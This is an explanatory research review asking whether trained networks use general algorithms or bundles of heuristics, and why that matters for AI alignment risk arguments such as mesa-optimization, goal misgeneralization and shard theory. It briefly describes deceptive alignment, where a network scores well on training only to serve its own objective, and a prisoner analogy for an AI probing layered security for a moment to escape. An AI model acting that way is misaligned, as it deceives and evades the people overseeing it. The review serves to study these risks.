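# Why it matters for AI alignment risk whether neural networks learn general algorithms or collections of heuristics

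## The dispute over algorithms and heuristics, and why risk arguments depend on it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process, usually gradient descent, runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network does well on the examples. This training scores the network's outputs but does not directly constrain how it produces them, so developers do not know what method the network uses unless they investigate it afterwards.

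A neural network can usually fit the same training examples by many different methods. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on other inputs. Researchers call situations that differ from those in training "out of distribution". These situations matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, because a system that behaves well in training may not behave well in them.

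Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce general procedures or large collections of narrow rules. Several well-known arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on one answer or the other. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a simple task, adding two numbers.

### One sum, two methods

To add 47 and 36, children learn at school to start with the right-hand digits. Adding 7 and 6 gives 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. Then they add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 83. The same steps work for numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has added before. In this report, an algorithm is a compact procedure like this one that gives right answers across a whole class of inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

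A system could also reach 83 without carrying. Suppose it has one rule that a number in the high 40s plus a number in the mid 30s gives a result in the 80s, and another that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 6 gives a result ending in 3. Only 83 satisfies both. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple learned rule that helps on some inputs but fails to apply or gives a wrong answer on others. The rule about the 80s doesn't apply to 470 + 36, so the system would need other rules for that sum.

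Nobody can tell from the answer 83 alone which method the network used. To find out, researchers can test it on longer numbers or unusual formats, or remove parts of the network and see how its answers change.

### What researchers found when they took parts out

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic arithmetic operations. To find which components mattered, they ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they isolated accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts.

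They then examined single neurons, the smallest computing units in the network. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the answers right. The activity of many of these neurons, plotted against the two input numbers, formed patterns a person can recognize. One neuron was strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even, or to its remainder after division by some small number. An automatic matching procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these.

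The main evidence comes from tests that removed neurons. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that type should help solve fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy fell only partway because each problem draws on several unrelated rules, and the remaining rules still favored the right answer. Switching off neurons of several types that matched a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of non-matching neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers checked. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorization.

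The errors fit that account. Nikankin and colleagues found that failed problems had more matching neurons on average, not fewer as one might expect, but that those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. They also note, as a limit of the study, that these models read a number such as 226 as a single unit, while the school method depends on separate digits. A model that reads digit by digit might work differently.

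The best-known evidence for the opposite view is older and comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. The clock had 113 positions, so the answer to a + b was the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

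The researchers worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, w·a and w·b, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the two with the textbook identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. For every candidate answer c it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum exactly when c is the right answer. A single cosine leaves some wrong candidates almost level with the right one, so the network does this at five different frequencies and adds the results. The five waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

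Removal gave a much clearer result here than in the language models. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. One compact procedure, rather than a collection of rules, explained the network's behavior. But the setting was very favorable. The task had a single clean structure and involved only 113 numbers, and training penalized large weights. Without that penalty, the late jump in accuracy did not occur.

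### Why the contrast is one of degree

Later work does not support a neat division in which small networks learn algorithms and large language models learn heuristics. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B and two models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found a bag of heuristics, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, built from a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles, much as the small transformer did. They could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, and they acknowledge that it may be one of several methods the same model uses.

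The two teams are largely describing the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever the result is even can be described as either a parity heuristic or part of a period-2 circle. In a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly finds that heuristic neurons appear to be parts of digit-by-digit circuits rather than an alternative to them.

The strongest case for a reusable procedure inside a language model comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than stepping around its circular representation of the months. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary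 sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum modulo a particular period.

So narrow parts combine into a whole that is fairly general but uneven. The model has a general mechanism for addition but a brittle one for converting sums into months, so it often computes the right sum and then fails to convert it. In one set of tests, for example, it reached 30 internally for "twenty months after October" but still gave the wrong month. Goodfire suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the addition mechanism is general because the number of weights is finite, which encourages reuse of one mechanism across related tasks during training.

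Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to using the two rules for 47 + 36. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the result and one that determines its last digit. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, so asking a model is a poor way to settle the question. If the estimate is always off by less than five and the last digit is always right, the combination gives the exact answer every time, so the two rough rules together form an algorithm. But the estimate must stay within five however large the numbers grow. For a sum near a hundred, that requires a precision of one part in twenty, and for a sum near a million, one part in 200,000. A system with fixed relative precision would do perfectly on short numbers and get steadily worse on long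 ones.

Larger models do get worse at addition as the numbers get longer, but their errors fit more than one explanation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 and found this decline in all of them. Two kinds of mistake, misaligning the two numbers and getting a borderline carry wrong, together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model that estimates roughly would be expected to get borderline carries wrong. But the carry errors were also largely consistent with a fixed chance of failure at each borderline column, which looks more like a noisy version of a real carrying procedure.

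The method a model uses can also depend on its instructions. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a Gemini Pro model's errors on plain addition followed an erratic pattern, possibly because it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When it was prompted to split the numbers into digits and write down every step, its errors followed a simple formula. A model may therefore follow an algorithm when it writes out its steps, even if it uses no such algorithm internally when it answers immediately.

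Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry inside Olmo-3-7B, a model with openly available training stages. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the model's internal activity. But in 64 test pairs, swapping in the activity for the opposite carry never produced the full answer expected from the swap, and a more refined method did so at most 12.5% of the time. The model may not use the carry in that form, or the intervention may have targeted the wrong place. Dalton sees no consensus in the field and thinks the truth is probably a mix of algorithms and heuristics, which seems right on this evidence.

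### The heuristics hypothesis and its weak point

Some researchers generalize from cases like these to neural networks as a whole. They propose the heuristics hypothesis, that everything a network does comes from many simple, local rules learned from the data, some of which use the outputs of others. The hypothesis has practical appeal because, if it is true, researchers might be able to understand a network one rule at a time.

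Some versions of the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis are unfalsifiable, as its advocates concede. With unlimited rules and freedom to combine them, one can describe any computation as a bag of heuristics. The small transformer's trigonometry would qualify, and so would a desktop computer, since each of its logic gates follows a trivial rule. The computer also shows that a system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. To make predictions, the hypothesis needs limits, for example on how many other rules each rule may depend on or how much information may pass between them, but nobody has yet settled on such limits.

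Advocates have still drawn some tentative conclusions for alignment. They suggest that if networks learn only heuristics, shard theory (the view that an agent's values consist of many context-bound influences) becomes more likely, sudden jumps in capability become less likely, and AI systems should be excellent at some things and still bad at others. The hypothesis alone doesn't establish these conclusions, which follow if rules accumulate slowly and stay narrow, but not if rules combine into a general mechanism like the one in Llama. Gradual change inside a network is also compatible with a sudden jump in what it can do. In the small transformer, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had grown gradually for a long time before accuracy on unseen pairs shot up.

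### Three questions that arguments about risk run together

How capable a system is, how its skills work internally, and whether it has one goal that carries over to new situations are separate questions. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of sums of numbers below 100 right, but researchers still disagree about how it does so. A pocket calculator runs a flawless algorithm and has no goal. A chess player may rely on thousands of remembered patterns, each useful in only some positions, and still play to win every game. So researchers can't conclude that a system is weak because it uses a bag of heuristics, or that it has a unified goal because they found an algorithm for one of its skills.

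The evidence from addition is almost entirely about how networks perform skills internally. It provides little information about goals, because adding two numbers does not require one, but it does show why the dispute matters for them. If a network pursued a goal through one general procedure, it could keep pursuing that goal in unfamiliar situations, just as carrying still works on longer numbers. If its apparent goal were instead the combined effect of many narrow rules, those rules might stop working together there, as the two rules for 47 + 36 would on longer numbers.

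"Risks from Learned Optimization", published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, assumes that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Research on goal misgeneralization assumes that a system can stay competent out of distribution while pursuing an unintended goal. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, assumes that reward builds up many separate influences on decisions, each active in some contexts, rather than a single objective. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", also from 2022, assumes that capabilities come to depend on something general enough to work far beyond training, while whatever kept the system aligned does not carry over.

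## Learned optimization: does training produce a search with its own objective?

A chess program can search possible continuations for the move that leads to the best-scoring position, or it can follow a long list of rules about which moves tend to be good. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that searches, and what such a network would search for. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching.

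Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible weights for ones that score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses in that search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective emerges in training, where gradient descent shapes it only indirectly, by scoring what the network does.

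They separate both of these from the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue based on its behavior alone. Even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but knowing this doesn't help predict anything. If a network does search, its behavioral objective should be more informative, because the network selects every action by the same standard.

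Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things will behave identically in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the agent that searches for red things will walk efficiently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. The agent's skill carries over to the new maze but its objective is wrong, which is worse than getting lost.

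More informative training data doesn't always help. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can turn on a lamp only by pressing a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses will both press as often as they can, so training that scores only behavior can't distinguish them. In the most dangerous case the paper considers, deceptive alignment, the network models the base objective and scores well on it only as a means to its own objective.

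### When training favors search

All of these failures require a network that searches, and Hubinger and colleagues did not think most networks in 2019 searched. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it seemed efficient to do most of the problem-solving during training. The researchers expected the usual result to be "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They argue that this changes as tasks become more varied, and they support the argument with a toy model.

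The model measures optimization power in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Training has a fixed budget of bits. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to each task, or on building a search that the network then runs on whatever task it meets. The best amount of search is

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

where

- N is the number of different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy;
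- P is the total optimization power that training supplies;
- x is the power that the network's own search adds on each task;
- f(x) is what training must spend to build a search of that power, which can't exceed P;
- x* is the value of x that gives the most total power per task.

The fraction is the amount of tuning each task receives. Training has to divide the total tuning among N tasks, but the search applies in full to every task.

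Suppose x units of search require f(x) = x² units of training, from a budget of P = 10,000. One more unit of search then takes about 2x more units of training, or 2x/N per task, so adding search helps until x reaches N/2 or the budget runs out.

| Tasks (N) | Best x | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
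| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

With one task, search is almost worthless. With 100 tasks it supplies 50 of the 125 units, and with 10,000 it supplies everything. (Under these numbers the budget already runs out at N = 200.)

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every task needs its own policy. In the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, one commenter pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If tasks can share heuristics, the tuning can be divided among fewer policies. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example fall into four families, and one set of heuristics serves each family. Then N is effectively 4, the best x drops from 50 to 2, and tuning supplies 2,499 units per task. Llama's reuse of neurons for sums, months and weekdays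 is a small real example of shared heuristics. So variety favors search only if the tasks differ in ways that shared heuristics can't cover.

Commenters also doubted that f(x) stays the same as N grows. Training must also supply the domain knowledge that a useful search needs, such as which options exist, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. The authors conceded that the cost depends partly on the environment, but expected most of the variation to come from how much optimization a task needs.

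One critic went further and argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another commenter offered a counterexample, a game in which players add letters to a string and a cryptographic function scrambles it after every turn. Nearby positions in that game share no patterns that a heuristic could use. The critic agreed but said the claim covered only realistic tasks, and admitted not knowing how to define them.

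### Short programs, fast programs and written reasoning

The solution that training finds also depends on the biases of the training process, and a bias towards short descriptions favors search. A procedure that solves any maze is shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues note that a training process with a strong enough bias of this kind might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

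A penalty on computing time, by contrast, discourages search, because a network answers faster if it has already learned the useful rules during training. But if the network searches anyway, the penalty favors a mesa-objective that is quick to evaluate over one that matches the base objective. A time penalty may therefore make search rarer and pseudo-alignment more common.

Transformers face a strict time penalty because each pass runs through a fixed number of layers. A search repeats the same step many times, so a network without a loop would need a similar mechanism in layer after layer. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues on these grounds that current networks probably contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities rather than a clean tree search. It compares them to a grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower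 calculation.

Written-out reasoning loosens this limit. A model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back can compute for much longer before it answers, and can keep partial results. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and recall information would favor mesa-optimization for this reason. A current model can propose a plan in text, notice a flaw and try another plan, even if each pass through the network relies on heuristics. People can read this part of the search. But the standard the model uses to judge its plans may still be in the weights, and could itself be a collection of heuristics.

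### What researchers found inside game-playing networks

Games allow a more direct test because researchers know what planning in them should look like. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. On its own, the network picks a move in one pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the network's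 activity from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on what it has stored about the square where the player's second move will land (the third move overall, counting the opponent's reply). Replacing the activity on that square in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the activity on the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

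Other tests supported this finding. One component often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. This link is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its type, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

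This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions, but not yet of search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, did not test whether the network compares several, and did not identify an objective. The network had also learned from records of an earlier version's tree search, so its look-ahead may come from imitating a search rather than from having to invent one.

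Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether the same network compares lines of play. The study used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activity on the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so the later consequences of both lines affect the choice. This is some evidence that the network compares plans, but it is limited because the probabilities must add up to one. Lowering the probability of one move therefore raises that of the other, even if the network evaluates the two lines separately.

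Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though those of the seventh were faint. The mechanism looks partly general and partly specialized. The same component handled the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, but it mattered most when a checkmate was coming, and another component mattered more in other positions. In some types of puzzle, no single component of this kind had a strong effect. Cruz couldn't determine whether the network plans or only matches sophisticated patterns, and he did not look for an explicit objective.

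The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a small network that learned the game from rewards alone and carries its internal state from one step to the next. A simple classifier applied to this state predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the state to indicate a different push, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

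The plan also improved when the agent had more time to compute. Six extra steps of computation at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent had learned to walk in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. When it could compute for six steps before moving, without losing reward, about 75% of the early circling disappeared.

Taufeeque and colleagues used "search" to mean generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they found that the network has a plan that controls its behavior, but they found no sign that it holds several plans at once or represents a plan's value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

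Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues changed their minds a year later. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to particular channels in the network, each of which stands for a direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The weights show that the network starts path segments at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other. When a segment hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes it. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. In one level with two equally good paths, cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both paths active.

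Here the network does compare plans, or at least pieces of plans. The procedure is also fairly general. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level once the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger.

The evidence for an explicit objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and regard the activity in the channels as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the channels don't record how long a path is. The network picks short paths because they connect first. So part of what looks like the agent's goal is a by-product of how it plans, and the same activity serves as both the plan and its score. The network meets a loose reading of the 2019 definition but probably not a strict one, because nobody has isolated an objective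 that is separate from the planning machinery. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal at all.

### Systems without a separable objective

The Sokoban network fits an objection that a critic raised in the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. The critic suggested that training might produce systems that have broad abilities, even in unfamiliar domains, but don't divide into an objective and capabilities that serve it. Such a system would have no single obvious mesa-objective to pursue out of distribution. The critic gave people as an example, because they are often unsure what their goals are and sometimes change them.

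*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* makes a similar point about the definition. Humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, yet most of what they do involves no explicit search against an explicit objective. The discussion also describes a small network that appears to maximize the number of keys it collects in a game but could be following just two rules: walk towards any key in sight, and otherwise move along the wall.

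A hybrid that spends only a small part of its time searching for ways to achieve a bad objective can be nearly as dangerous as a system that does nothing else. One reply in the same discussion illustrates this with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol never plans one, and Bob lives like Carol but spends an hour a day working on a way out. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time have a 99.999% chance of holding Carol, if they fail independently. Bob, like Alice, will look for a moment when all five fail together, but more slowly.

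Hybrids do undermine a favored way of dealing with the problem. If a network kept its objective in one place, researchers could hope to find it in the weights and check it. A system like Bob may have no objective that can be located this way. The critic who raised the objection thought hybrids could be more dangerous than clean optimizers, because their objectives might change, or safer, because people might be able to convince them to adopt goals similar to ours.

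Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, later agreed that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific for the practical worry. He would keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the standard that training used to select it, whatever form those goals take inside the system. That claim still holds if networks turn out to be mostly heuristics, but we could then no longer expect a network to pursue one fixed objective everywhere, unless something other than search keeps its behavior consistent.

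## Goal misgeneralization and shard theory: what trained agents learn to pursue

An agent's behavior can suggest that it learned the wrong goal even if nobody has found a search or a stored objective inside it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments on this problem. The agents were trained on simple video games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that led to reward.

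In goal misgeneralization, an agent in an unfamiliar situation still acts competently but pursues something other than what training rewarded, as in the maze with red doors. Langosco and colleagues think this could be more dangerous than an agent that stops functioning, for example by getting stuck in a corner, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is flawless. The agent then scores badly on that reward, whereas an agent with a badly written reward scores well while doing something nobody wanted.

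"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines what it means to pursue a wrong goal competently by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability that a goal-seeker would take this path, averaged over the goals it might have, and p_dev(τ) the probability that a device following a fixed rule would take it, averaged over possible rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers had to judge the agents' goals from their behavior.

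### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the best known of these games, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

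The training levels varied a lot in layout, which taught the agent to get through new ones, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin probably influenced them a little.

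In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered.

### A goal or a habit?

Both a goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level and a habit of moving right would explain what the CoinRun agent did. To investigate further, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

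This was odd given the agent's training, which used an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. An actor that consistently pursued the states the critic rated highest would therefore have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the critic had learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned its own proxy for the wall.

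In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. An agent with an accurate model of the game and a goal of owning keys would not do that, since it already had those keys. A rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" explains this behavior better.

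The maze agent looks more goal-directed than the CoinRun agent, because the route to the corner can lead in any direction and a simple habit of moving up and right would often get it stuck. A similar test would help with CoinRun, using a level where the only route to the end starts by going left. An agent that aims for the end should go left, while one with a habit of moving right should push against the obstacle in its way.

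None of these results requires a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without one and that their work does not demonstrate one. The findings therefore still hold if networks are mostly collections of heuristics, but the danger is harder to estimate in that case, because a heuristic aimed at the wrong goal does damage only in situations where it still produces competent behavior.

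### How shards form

According to shard theory, training normally produces results like the one in CoinRun. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed the theory to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research center where Turner then worked, describes these values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards formed and particular contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, this builds a shard that favors friendship in relevant situations.

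Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby happens to drink some, and the taste of sugar triggers a reward. This strengthens a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in front of the baby.

Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, and so builds a world model. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and drinks. The reward also strengthens turning around in situations where the world model places juice out of sight. After many repetitions, the reflex depends on the concept of juice and where it is, and no longer only on seeing it.

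Later the baby learns to make crude plans, because predicting what a movement will bring into view also leads to reward. By then the baby has other shards too, perhaps one for playing with friendly adults. Turning back and forth between the juice and an adult gets the baby neither, so the baby learns to do this less. Pope and Turner describe the resulting compromise between shards as bidding. The juice shard pushes for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, in whatever ways have worked before, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind. By default, a shard doesn't make plans itself.

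*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) translates this into machine learning terms by treating shards as cached behaviors. Common reinforcement learning methods train a network to repeat what earned reward before, rather than to work out each time which action would earn the most. The network can therefore be good at earning reward without aiming for it. On this view, the CoinRun agent moved right before every coin, so training strengthened moving right, and the agent has no distorted copy of the reward. Caching alone does not explain why the behavior should split into separate shards, which the post treats as a further puzzle.

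### Nine claims, some bolder than others

By December 2022, shard theory had grown into nine main claims:

1. Shards are a good model of what agents consist of.
2. Most shards care about things in the agent's world model, such as juice, rather than about sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent optimizes.
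5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context will gain power over the others.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path that training took, and relatively little on the network's architecture.
7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing which rewards it gets and when.
8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for AI alignment.
9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

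The fifth claim brings shard theory closer to the view it opposes. Suppose a person has a shard for being healthy and another for candy. If the health shard can plan ahead, it will steer the person away from the candy store. The candy shard then never becomes active, receives no more reinforcement and slowly loses influence. An agent that starts with many narrow influences could therefore end up under the control of a few that apply everywhere. (Whether the remaining shards would survive an agent's reflection on its own values is a separate dispute, in which Nate Soares is a prominent critic.)

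The eighth claim is consistent with the existence of agents like the one in CoinRun. Shard theorists think it is a mistake to require an agent's goal to match its reward. If developers understood which values a given course of training produces, they could use an imperfect reward that reliably produces good ones. The eighth claim therefore depends on the seventh, that developers can learn to do this.

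A sympathetic critic of the nine claims doubted that values would stay so far from reward. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for reward work in all of them, so training should favor agents that aim at reward itself. CoinRun gives this some support, since varying the coin's position in 2% of training levels did much to teach agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The critic also questioned the claim that architecture matters little. The small transformer that learned modular addition used a handful of frequencies, while a simpler type of network used up to 50. Even copies of the transformer settled on different frequencies when they started from different random weights, which suggests that what an agent learns may be hard to control through rewards alone.

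### Is it a theory, and what is in the middle?

Another critic complained that shard theory is not even a hypothesis and mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are just sets of heuristics. The critic wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts, and thought shard theorists were avoiding that question because they were eager to reject the picture of a perfectly rational agent. Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is.

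Turner replied that "assume heuristics" usually means assuming a collection of shallow statistical rules. Shard theory describes rules that link together and gradually build up intelligence, and it is largely about the order in which that happens. The two views differ in emphasis, but the difference doesn't yet give researchers much to test. Shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, and the heuristics hypothesis has much the same weakness.

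A related complaint was that the theory doesn't explain how simple rules, such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", develop into shards that resemble rational agents and negotiate with each other. The critic suspected that the theory had only moved the original mystery inside the agent. Turner pointed to the juice story as a partial answer and thought the gap was smaller than the critic claimed, but agreed that it was substantial. He later reported experimental evidence that a maze-solving network had developed several influences on its behavior that depended on the situation.

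The risk depends on whether an AI's shards stay reflexes or become planners. An AI made of reflexes would be dangerous mainly through accidents, while one made of planners could pursue several wrong goals at once, or whichever goal prevailed.

### What maze agents prefer after retraining

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence on several of the nine claims. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal. The other 96 learned one goal and then trained again, usually on a different one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair. The objects included a color and two shapes that no agent had met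 in training.

The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in training told them how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

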